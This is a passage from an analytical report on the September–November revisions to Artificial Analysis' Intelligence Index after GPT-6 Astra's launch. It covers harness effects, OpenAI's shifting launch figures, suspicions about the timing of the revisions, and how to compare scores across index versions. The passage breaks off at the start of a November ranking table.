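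That reversal would fit with Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found in May that Claude models tended to do better on software, and worse on math, than their overall scores implied, although the math gap seemed to be narrowing. Even without fixed weights, a model's overall score therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch collects.

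### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The organization behind the test published two results, 99.9% and 62.7%, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness:

| Astra's effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
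|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A game takes many separate requests to the model. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra has less to work out again. On the games it solved with both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Effort level made a big difference in the standard harness and hardly any with the adapter, which suggests that memory was the main obstacle.

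ARC Prize regards both results as valid measures of different things. The adapter shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, so its 62.7% is the better figure for a ranking.

OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Its footnote mentions a special harness only for Astra, so the other two scores presumably come from the standard one. If so, the fair comparison uses Astra's standard-harness score of 62.7%, which is about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's. This is strong evidence of a gain over Sol. OpenAI listed no score for Fable 5.1, so these results don't show how Astra compares with it.

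### Arena's user comparisons

Arena collects votes from people who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, so its rankings are a useful check on tests marked by other models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Astra joined the web development board on 5 September, the agent board on 8 September and the text board on 11 September. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, Arena therefore had no ranking of Astra, and when Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, Arena had only the web development ranking.

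Arena added Astra to its vision and document boards on 13 September and to its search board a month later. The changelog lists these additions without ranks, so it doesn't show whether users preferred Astra or Fable 5.1. On the search board, Arena entered Astra at max effort and Fable 5.1 at high, so their ranks there would not compare the two models at their best. The agent board ranks models partly on behavior such as file downloads and retries. Arena changed how it scores two of these signals on 30 September and 12 October.

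### OpenAI's launch figures

OpenAI's launch table has 38 rows with scores for both Astra and Sol, and Astra is ahead in all of them. Seventeen rows include Fable 5.1, and Astra is ahead of it in 15. The exceptions are Humanity's Last Exam with tools and the Intelligence Index itself, for which OpenAI reported Artificial Analysis's unfavorable first result.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI chose the rows and several of the tests are its own. The size of Astra's lead is more informative:

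| Test, as OpenAI reported it | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 52.6% | 22.4% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 37.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
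| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | – |

Astra's lead over Sol ranges from 1.4 percentage points on DeepSWE to 42.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, so an index could show almost no gain or a very large one depending on which of these tests it included. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of AutomationBench. Astra beat Sol by more than 20 points on both in OpenAI's table, and Artificial Analysis found a similar gap on Terminal-Bench. The outside results therefore support the scores behind the revised ranking, but they don't show how much those tests should count.

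The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less even than it looks in the table. OpenAI left Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refuses most of their questions. On one security test, OpenAI instead used the score of Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code on FrontierCode, where Astra led by only 2.4 points.

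### The changes to the launch post

OpenAI changed some of its figures after publishing them. It first put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article in Fortune, traced the changes through archived copies. Several figures later changed again:

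| Figure in OpenAI's post | 3 September, first version | 3 September, after 5 p.m. | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

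By 5 September, all five figures had returned to their original values. Until then, the post had overstated Astra's lead in math. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and back to about 10. The percentages correspond almost exactly to a set of 41 problems. If the test is that size, Fable 5.1's score fell by four problems and then rose by four.

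Not every change helped Astra. The temporary ExploitBench figure doubled the security-test score of Astra's predecessor, and OpenAI also raised the HealthBench Professional scores of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by one or two points.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It would not say why it had withdrawn the post, except that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

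Random variation could explain the math scores, but the hallucination rate is harder to judge. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items its internal test contains. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a second run could easily give 2%. With 2,000 items, the standard error is under half a point, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test also appears to measure a model's false claims about its own abilities, so its 4.2% can't be compared with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured on factual questions.

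OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before publication, apparently by choosing a different effort setting. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result for max effort with the adapter. The published score of 99.9% is the result for high effort. Using the higher score follows OpenAI's stated rule for its table, which is to report the best score at any effort level.

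Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a figure. Such explanations would have cleared up most of the confusion here, because readers saw several versions of the same numbers without being told why they differed.

### Which claims hold up

Astra's improvement over Sol doesn't depend on the figures OpenAI changed. Astra led Sol in every version of the post, and ARC Prize measured a large gain under its own standard conditions. The first Intelligence Index result, which showed the two models level, is the outlier and probably reflects the mix of tests in version 4.1.1 more than a lack of progress.

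Evidence from outside OpenAI also supports the claim that Astra equalled Fable 5.1. The two models were almost level in Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. Apart from Humanity's Last Exam, little outside evidence supports a five-point deficit like the one on launch day. But the evidence that Astra passed Fable 5.1 is strong only for some kinds of work, such as math and business workflows. In software engineering, OpenAI's table favors Astra and the unconfirmed ECI figures favor Fable, so the overall evidence fits a tie better than a win for either model.

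## The dispute over the timing of the revisions

Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on Friday 4 September, a day after its Index had shown GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 followed the following Monday. Other evaluations mostly agree with the revised ranking, but changing a test right after an awkward result invites suspicion. Developers who discussed the revision online disagreed about whether the old Index had been wrong, whether Astra's score had prompted the change, and how much that mattered.

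### The company's explanation

Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 as an early release of parts of version 5, which it had been planning and building for months. Version 4 had launched eight months earlier, and the company had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the Index stable while developers launched major models. By early September, it thought the field was moving too fast to wait. It also promised more incremental releases soon, so readers had three days' notice that something like version 4.3 was coming.

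With version 4.3, Artificial Analysis added that each change in the two revisions "stands on its own merits". It argued that the changes brought the Index closer to real-world work, added private tests and reduced saturation. People had criticized the timing by then, and the phrase reads like a reply to them. But it addresses only the content of the changes, which could be sound and still have been released at a convenient moment.

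Neither announcement mentions the tie between Astra and Sol on 3 September. The company's stated reason for the revisions, the speed of recent progress, doesn't settle whether the tie played a part. Astra was the third major launch in three days, after Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3.

The two parts of the explanation are also somewhat at odds. If the aim was to keep the Index stable through launches, the day after a launch was a strange time to change it, because customers are then comparing the new model with its rivals. OpenAI was also still rolling Astra out to its users. But in 2026 the company might have had to wait a long time for a week without a launch. Even one commenter who disliked the timing expected the company to reply that no date would have been perfect.

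### The critics' case

That commenter made the mildest complaint. They alleged nothing improper, but said that the update gave OpenAI a boost and would have looked better if it had come before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra.

Others thought the company had hurried out the new version because it saw that its own result looked silly. They considered the old Index plainly wrong, since people who had tried Astra found it much better than Sol and other benchmarks showed the same. One of them also thought that changing the Index this way was unscientific.

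These two opinions are compatible. An example with invented numbers shows why a test can be biased even if every change to it is sound.

Suppose a new model is really 3 points better than its predecessor. No set of ten tests measures this exactly, so suppose also that half of all sensible versions of an index would show a gain of 6 points and the other half would show no gain. The choice of version then matters a lot for this model, but no version is unfair if chosen before the results are known, since the average gain across versions is the true 3 points.

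Now suppose the tester expects new models to beat old ones. If the first version shows a gain of 6, the tester leaves it alone. If it shows 0, the tester switches to another sensible version, without looking at that version's results first. There are four equally likely cases:

| Gain on the first version | Gain on the second version | Final result if the tester revises only after a 0 | Final result if the tester always revises |
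|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average: 3** | **3** | **4.5** | **3** |

The tester who revises only after a disappointing result overstates progress by 1.5 points on average. The whole error comes from the third row, where the first version scored the model too high and nobody checked for a problem.

The criticism doesn't show that the new score is wrong in any particular case, such as Astra's. In the two rows of the example where the tester revised after a 0, the final result averages 3 points, which is correct. The bias is in the long-run record, because the tester revises after unlucky results but not after lucky ones.

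A single revision can be biased too, if the tester keeps revising until the result looks right. Suppose the tester tries a third version whenever the second also shows a gain of 0. After a disappointing first result, the final gain is 6 points in three cases out of four, or 4.5 on average. Artificial Analysis doesn't seem to have worked this way. Version 4.2 already put Astra four points ahead of Sol, which was not a disappointing result, but the company still revised the Index again three days later.

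Choosing the changes while knowing the scores has a similar effect, and this concern is harder to dismiss. Artificial Analysis wrote that it was bringing forward "a subset of the changes" it had planned for version 5, so it had to choose which ones to include. Even if the full plan favored no model, the subset could favor Astra, and by 7 September Astra's results on both of the tests that version 4.3 added were public.

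### Were the changes improvements?

The revisions were mostly justified, and the reasons for several were visible before Astra came out. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI listed scores between 92.6% and 95.3% for five models older than Astra. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were also close to the test's ceiling, and the faulty answer keys in the long-document test needed fixing whichever model's score they had lowered.

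The case for other changes is weaker, since τ³-Banking was far from saturated and GDP.pdf is public.

The weights are even harder to judge, because no experiment can show that reading professional documents should supply 10% of a general score. Artificial Analysis seems to have reconsidered that figure. In version 5, it halved the weight of GDP.pdf, the test of this skill, to 5%, but left the weights of the other three tests it had added in September unchanged. Of the two tests new to version 4.2, only GDP.pdf had helped Astra.

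Agreement with other evaluations offers some support. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee confirmed the Epoch AI scores that had circulated after the launch, which put Astra four points ahead of Sol. An index that shows a clear gap between Astra and Sol is therefore more believable than one that shows none. However, a tester that treats agreement with other rankings as proof of quality will tend to revise its index whenever the index disagrees with them, and the index will gradually stop adding information of its own.

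The revisions also left the Index at odds with at least one popular opinion. One developer had complained that it ranked Claude Opus 5 above Claude Fable 5, which was the better model in the developer's experience. Opus 5 led by one point on both version 4.1.1 and version 4.3.

### Did Astra's score trigger the revisions?

There is strong evidence that Artificial Analysis could not have put version 4.2 together in a day, whatever its reasons for the release date. It had published AA-Briefcase in June and its first results on AutomationBench-AA, the workflow test, in early July. A single run of AA-Briefcase on Claude Fable 5 cost more than $2,800 (91 tasks at over $31 each). To estimate the Index's margin of error, the company repeated every version 4.2 test more than ten times on certain models.

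Artificial Analysis probably knew Astra's score before the public did. OpenAI published the score in its launch post, at 61.2 against 60.9 for Sol, so Artificial Analysis must have finished testing by then. It would have had more than a day to consider the result, but not the months that the tests required.

Even if the company revised the Index once a month, a revision unrelated to any launch would come out the day after Astra's launch only about 3% of the time, so pure coincidence is unlikely. The company didn't claim coincidence, however. It had been holding updates back during launches, and a company waiting for a crowded launch week to end would publish on about the same day as one reacting to a bad result, so the date alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

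An earlier revision offers a partial comparison. On 10 June, Fable 5 took first place on the Index, nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 six days later. Fable 5 also led that version's most heavily weighted test, with a rating of 1,818 against 1,638 for Claude Opus 4.8. The company therefore revised the Index soon after a launch even though a new Anthropic flagship's win was not an awkward result that needed fixing. This is only one precedent, and a six-day gap is less suspicious than a one-day gap.

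The details of the launch result provide the best circumstantial evidence for a reaction. One commenter noticed that Astra had scored 51 on the company's separate Agentic Index, seven points below Sol. At the time, the agent category of the main Index consisted of GDPval-AA v2 and τ³-Banking. If the Agentic Index used the same two tests, as seems likely, they were largely responsible for the strange tie. Version 4.2 cut the weights of these two tests the most, from 34% to 15% combined, and version 4.3 removed τ³-Banking.

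Those cuts have an innocent explanation, since both tests are public and most of the weight removed from them went to AA-Briefcase, which is private. But a company looking for the cause of Astra's poor result would also have identified these two tests.

Artificial Analysis also appears to have rushed the releases somewhat. It published two revisions in four days, though a single one would have been simpler if all the September changes had been ready. One user remarked that the company had not yet run version 4.2 on all its models when it published the new ranking.

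Astra's launch probably affected when the company published the revisions, though most of the material in them was older. It is less certain whether the low score affected the timing or only the end of a busy week did. A draft of version 4.2 dated August, with the weights filled in, would settle much of the question. The announcements refer to months of planning but don't include such a draft.

### The tests in OpenAI's launch post

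Critics can also point to the two tests that version 4.3 added. The OpenAI launch post opened with charts of five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its own version of AutomationBench to its Index. Version 5 added Terminal-Bench Science, another of the five, with a weight of 15%.

The timing of the revisions is less suspicious than it looks. The Index already included Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis described the change as completing its upgrade to the benchmark's latest edition. Including the workflow test was more of a choice, but Artificial Analysis had been running it for two months. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis also had similar reasons to like these benchmarks. A developer with a strong new model wants hard tests that older models fail, and a tester wants them when its old tests no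 longer separate the leading models.

OpenAI's figures also gave little indication of how much Terminal-Bench 4.0 would help Astra against Fable 5.1. They showed Astra ahead by only 2.1 percentage points, which would be worth 0.2 points on the Index. Artificial Analysis measured a lead of 7.1 percentage points using the mini-SWE-agent harness. The harness may therefore have mattered more than the choice of test, and OpenAI's charts can't explain the choice of harness.

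Version 4.2, the first of the revisions, added two tests, neither of which appeared in the tables of results in OpenAI's launch post. This is evidence against the idea that Artificial Analysis took its tests from that post.

### Commercial ties to AI companies

Artificial Analysis works with many of the companies whose products it measures, as it did with Anthropic before the release of Fable 5.1. It also relies on outside companies such as Zapier and Surge AI for tests.

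On 25 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an alliance of companies to support a new index of cyber defense. The launch partners were Nvidia, IBM, Vercel and the smaller firm Collinear AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The index combined open benchmarks with others contributed by partners. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use and releases its own language models. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis called one of these models the leading open-weight model from the United States and separately published speed results for Nvidia's hardware.

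Test suppliers also have ties to AI developers. FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15% in version 5, comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In OpenAI's launch post, a senior Cognition researcher praised Astra and announced that Devin would use it from the first day. Such ties are common in a field where the people who know enough to write a hard test often work for, or sell to, the companies whose models will be tested.

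Artificial Analysis bases its claim to independence mainly on its working methods. Its staff run the tests themselves, and it says its private test sets make it harder for labs to game the results. These measures protect the ranking from the developers, but the critics objected to the company's own decisions about which tests to include and when, which the measures don't address. Neither September announcement discusses how the company makes money or what business it does with the developers it ranks.

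### Did anyone mean to favor OpenAI?

Commercial ties suggest a possible motive but don't show that anyone acted on it. Here they also suggest conflicting motives, since the company had worked with Anthropic on the model that lost its lead.

Every leading model's score fell, but this is weak evidence about intent because Astra's fell the least. The large weight given to AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 did better than Astra, is somewhat better evidence against favoritism, though it may have barely affected the Index.

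Sol, OpenAI's older flagship, provides stronger evidence because the revisions hurt it. Sol was about two points behind Opus 5 and one point behind Fable 5 on version 4.1.1, but four and three points behind them on version 4.3. A general tilt toward OpenAI's models should have helped Sol as well. The revisions helped one model, the one with the surprising score. This pattern fits an attempt to correct an implausible result better than an attempt to please OpenAI, although OpenAI had good reason to welcome a larger gap between its new model and its old one.

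The company also passed up changes that would have helped Astra more. It raised the weight of SciCode, a programming test on which Fable 5.1 was ahead, from 8% to 10%. It kept GDPval-AA v2 at 10%, although version 5 would drop that test completely. On the estimate that Fable 5.1 led it by 8.7 percentage points, removing it from version 4.3 would have turned an exact tie into a lead for Astra of

8.7 × 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 1.0 point

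Artificial Analysis could also have helped Astra by adding Terminal-Bench Science in September. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 12 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on version 0.1 of that test, the version that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists for the current Index. Adding it with a weight of 10% would have shifted the scores by more than a point in Astra's favor. Artificial Analysis may not have been ready to run the test. But anyone determined to put Astra alone in first place had easy ways to do so, and could have defended all of them as early parts of version 5.

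The order of events also doesn't fit the claim that Artificial Analysis revised the Index to help OpenAI. If it had wanted to spare OpenAI an embarrassing score, it would have made more sense to revise the Index before Astra's launch. But the old version was still in use on launch day, when Astra got the most attention, and OpenAI had to publish a score almost identical to that of Astra's predecessor.

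None of this rules out unintentional bias. An honest tester who believes that Astra is excellent will find faults more quickly in the tests on which it does badly, even without wanting to help OpenAI.

### A fixed schedule

One commenter suggested that Artificial Analysis commit to updating the Index at fixed intervals, whatever the latest ranking looked like. The commenter argued that people who run experiments always learn from their results and reasonably adjust their methods, but that they usually do so only when the results look bad. The fixed schedule was meant to address this regardless of anyone's motives.

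If the index's revisions came out on dates announced in advance, a flattering result would face the same review as a disappointing one, and nobody could infer from the release date what the company thought of a new model. Hardly anyone would have objected to version 4.2 if it had come out on a date announced in June.

Revising the index only on scheduled dates has drawbacks. Tests can become saturated within months, and the company would have to keep publishing a ranking it no longer believed in until the next date. Developers could launch a model just before the scheduled removal of a test on which it did well. Corrections of plain errors, such as a wrong answer key, shouldn't wait at all, so the company would need an exception for repairs, and people would argue about what counted as a repair.

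Even with a fixed schedule, the company could still choose the new tests and weights after seeing how the latest models had done on them. To prevent that, it would have to publish the full list of tests and weights some weeks in advance, then apply it to every model, including any released in the meantime. It could also adopt a rule for removing tests, such as dropping a test once models from three developers score above 95% on it.

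Some of the damage to trust came simply from the company rewriting its launch article on Astra, which removed the original result from the page. Its article on the cyber defense index carries a notice that it is the original and shows the results as of launch, with a link to the live ranking. Keeping the original Astra article with a similar notice would have let readers see both results and judge the revision for themselves.

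## Comparing scores across versions of the Index

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the version of the Index in use on 3 September, 57 on the version released the next day and 53 on the one released on 7 September. The scores fell because the tests got harder; the model was the same each time.

Scores like these are easy to misread because people often quote them without a version number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported the model's score of 66 without saying which version of the Index it came from. A reader who saw 53 on the company's site a week later could have concluded that Fable 5.1 had lost a fifth of its ability.

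Over longer periods, the top score can fall even as models improve. The blogger datamager noticed that it was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Using archived copies of the leaderboard, the blogger found that one version change shifted the published scores by about 30% on average.

### Why subtraction fails

Suppose model A has a score on version 1 of the Index and model B has a score on version 2. The difference between the two scores has two parts:

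B₂ − A₁ = (B₂ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

When model A is scored on an older version of the Index and model B on a newer one, the difference between their scores combines B's lead over A on the newer version with the change in A's own score between versions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, six points more than the 47 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the same version. But Sol had scored 61 on version 4.1.1, and comparing Astra's 53 with that score makes Astra look eight points worse, because the change in tests lowered Sol's score by 14 points.

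The size of a point can also change between versions, so a five-point lead on one version is not equivalent to a five-point lead on another. On version 4.3, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in late September, scored 10 points higher at its top effort level than at its lowest. Artificial Analysis found a 20-point gap on version 5, released in October.

### Linking two versions

The usual way to compare scores across versions is to score some of the same models on both and use the differences to estimate the effect of the change. Four models other than Astra have published scores on both version 4.1.1 and version 4.3. The score for Fable 5.1 fell by 13 points, Claude Opus 5 by 12, and Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol by 14 each, an average of about 13. Subtracting 13 from a model's version 4.1.1 score should therefore give a rough estimate of its version 4.3 score.

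This works well for those four models. If you predict each one's new score from the average drop of the other three, the error is always less than two points. But for Astra, the method predicts 48, and its actual score was 53.

The link fails for Astra because its strengths and weaknesses were concentrated in the tests that changed. Linking assumes that both versions measure the same thing and differ only in difficulty. That is roughly true of the SAT, the American college entrance exam that datamager uses as a model. New students get mostly new questions, but some questions of known difficulty repeat, which makes the scores comparable. Artificial Analysis changed the kind of task being tested when it replaced simulated bank customers with business workflows.

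Rescaling the scores as well as shifting them doesn't make the two versions comparable, because no single factor fits every model. The spread between GPT-6.1 Sol's effort levels doubled from version 4.3 to version 5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew by less than half, from 20 points to 29.

Saturated tests are also poor links between versions of the Index. Sol and Opus 5 had nearly equal scores on the old command-line test but were far apart on the new one.

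Rescoring models also costs money. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, testing that model at its top setting on version 4.3.2 cost $8,708. Reusing results from unchanged tests saves some money, but older models still tend not to be rescored. On 2 November, six days after version 5 came out, Raschka could find version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that Artificial Analysis covers. He stores each version's scores separately and leaves a gap where one is missing, which is good practice for anyone keeping such a list. Some totals on the company's pages are only estimates, published while a test is pending, and can't be used to measure the effect of a new version.

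Even small updates to the Index can affect comparisons between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that version 4.3.1 introduced newer judge models for the two office-work tests, and that version 4.3.2 changed how the company calculates ratings from the judges' verdicts. The second change shifted the ratings but mostly preserved the order of the models.

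### South Korea's model competition

The South Korean government runs a programme in which domestic companies compete to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. The programme used the Index in its second round. Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, scored 47, the highest of the entrants, but was eliminated after the overall assessment, according to *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24.

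The result set off a dispute over "benchmaxxing", which means training a model to raise its benchmark scores instead of its general ability. The claims don't prove that Motif did this. A model can also lead on the Index but lose overall because the other criteria measure different things.

Astra first scored 61 on the Index, the same as its predecessor, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had greeted it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Critics of the Index in Korea could now also argue that if it failed to measure that much progress, its scores for Korean models might be wrong too. Some people called for rethinking how the third round should use the Index. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, told 서 that a gap between benchmarks and real use is unavoidable and warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks.

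The article appeared on 7 September, the same day as version 4.3 and three days after Artificial Analysis had replaced the version the article discussed. The debate over round three was therefore partly about a version of the Index that had already been replaced.

Motif 3 scored 47, the same as Sol on version 4.3, but Sol had scored 61 before the revisions. To measure progress since the second round, the programme's organizers would have to rerun that round's models on the new version. Ranking entrants within one round is easier, provided that all of them are tested on the same version and the organizers choose it before seeing any results. Announcing revision dates in advance, as one critic of the September changes proposed, would help the organizers make that choice in time.

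Private tests partly address the concern that models are tuned to the tests, and their share of the Index has more than tripled since August. The Index is also mostly in English. Artificial Analysis measures Korean in its Multilingual Index, which a programme for domestic models could reasonably want to count as well.

### Version 5

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October. It has nine component tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

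| Category in version 5 | Component test | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | – | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | – | 15% | No |
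| | CritPt (now a harder subset of version 2) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience (now version 1.1) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| | Humanity's Last Exam (now HLE-Diamond) | 10% | 10% | No |
| Removed | GDPval-AA | 10% | – | No |
| | SciCode | 10% | – | No |
| | AA-LCR | 5% | – | No |

Tests with private questions or answers now supply 60% of the score, up from 45%.

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. The agent has to make a change good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. Tests and a judge model check the work against a list of criteria. An attempt scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking or if the agent looked up the solution. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from fields such as biology, physics and mathematics, which an agent carries out through a command line.

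Version 5 also uses new editions of three older tests. HLE-Diamond, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images. It replaces the 2,158 text-only questions the Index used before. CritPt's creators revised the physics test, and the Index uses the 40 problems left after removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Artificial Analysis revised its own AA-Omniscience and cut it from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Models scored two points lower on average on the test's combined measure of knowledge and hallucination, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

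All four tests added in September stayed in the Index, and only GDP.pdf lost weight. GPQA Diamond did not return. The company had corrected the grading of SciCode and AA-LCR in September, in version 4.2, but dropped both tests less than eight weeks later. Saturation doesn't seem to be the reason, since datamager had projected in the summer that AA-LCR would separate the leading models until early 2027 and SciCode until after 2028.

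Astra and Fable 5.1 had already lost their shared first place by then. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, scored 58 on version 4.3.2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 56. Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol only one point behind Astra. But Astra and Fable 5.1 were still level with each other at 53, and version 5 ended that too:

| Model (best setting) | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 | Change |
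|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 50* | −3 |

\* Version inferred from the cost per task.

The score of 50 for Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which lists it as the model's best score, at xhigh effort and a cost of $10.85 per task. That cost fits version 5 better than version 4.3, because the model cost $13.04 per task at max effort on version 5 and $7.63 on version 4.3.

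Astra therefore led Fable 5.1 by about seven points. Published scores account for nearly three of them. Removing GDPval-AA, on which Fable 5.1 had an estimated lead of 8.7 percentage points, added 0.9 points to Astra's lead. Terminal-Bench-Science added about 1.8, if OpenAI's figures for the two models are right, and HLE-Diamond, on which Astra scored 64% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%, added 0.4. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf reduced the lead by about 0.4. The rest must have come from the other changes, probably including the new coding test and the harder physics problems.

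The complete version 5 suited Astra much better than the parts of it introduced in September. This weakens the suspicion that Artificial Analysis picked those parts from its version 5 plan because they suited Astra. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the company could have changed the plan after September, and it chose the tests both times. But version 5 also ranked an Anthropic model first.

The new version affected the standing of open-weight models, which anyone can download, even more. The gap between the best of them and the leader grew from three points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. (The company counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its developer had not yet released the weights.) No open model got worse when the version changed, so the nine extra points don't measure how far open models fell behind between September and October, though the harder tests may have exposed a real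 weakness that the old ones missed.

### The Progress Index

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, which it describes as a single, consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. Artificial Analysis estimates the scores with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way.

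Epoch's formula shows how such a scale can connect an old test to a new one. With every slope set to 1, a model that scores a fraction p on a test has

capability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an older model scores 90% on an old test with a difficulty of 0. Its capability is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the same model scores 40% on a new test, that test's difficulty is 2.2 + ln(0.6/0.4), or about 2.6. A newer model that takes only the new test and scores 60% has a capability of 2.6 + ln(0.6/0.4), or about 3.0. The newer model ranks higher, even though its 60% on the new test is lower than the older model's 90% on the old one.

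datamager built an unofficial index of this kind from the company's published results, before the Progress Index came out. The scale gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 1,200. GPT-5 stands at 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,900, so the best score rose by more than 300 points in the same year that the top of the official Index fell from 69 to 61. When the blogger scored unchanged models again with a new set of tests, their results moved by no more than 1%.

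A continuous scale thus addresses the complaint that scores fall while models improve. In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis now uses its continuous scale, the Progress Index, for charts of progress over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for charts of current leaders. The company also uses the Progress Index to track the price of reaching a given level of capability, which would make little sense if the level changed with every revision.

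Epoch's method answers the September objections less well. Someone still has to choose the tests, and a collection with more command-line work will favor models that are good at it. The method also gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that a model is ahead in business workflows but behind in polished office documents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, makes this simplification deliberately and describes the work as an early attempt to combine benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead scores each model on four abilities, partly because Claude models' results follow a pattern that one general ability doesn't explain.

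Scores on a linked scale may also change, because new results can alter the estimated difficulty of a test, and with it the scores of models tested long before. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* criticizes Epoch's index for this. datamager avoids the problem by freezing published scores, but this also preserves any early mistakes.

On such a scale, Astra's first results would probably have caused less trouble. The company could have added the September tests without discarding the old results, and Astra's estimate would have shifted as evidence came in. But the order of two closely matched models would still have depended on which tests the company added.

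### The ranking in November

Newer models have since overtaken both of the September leaders. By 17 November, the main results on version 5 were as follows:

| Model (best setting) | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
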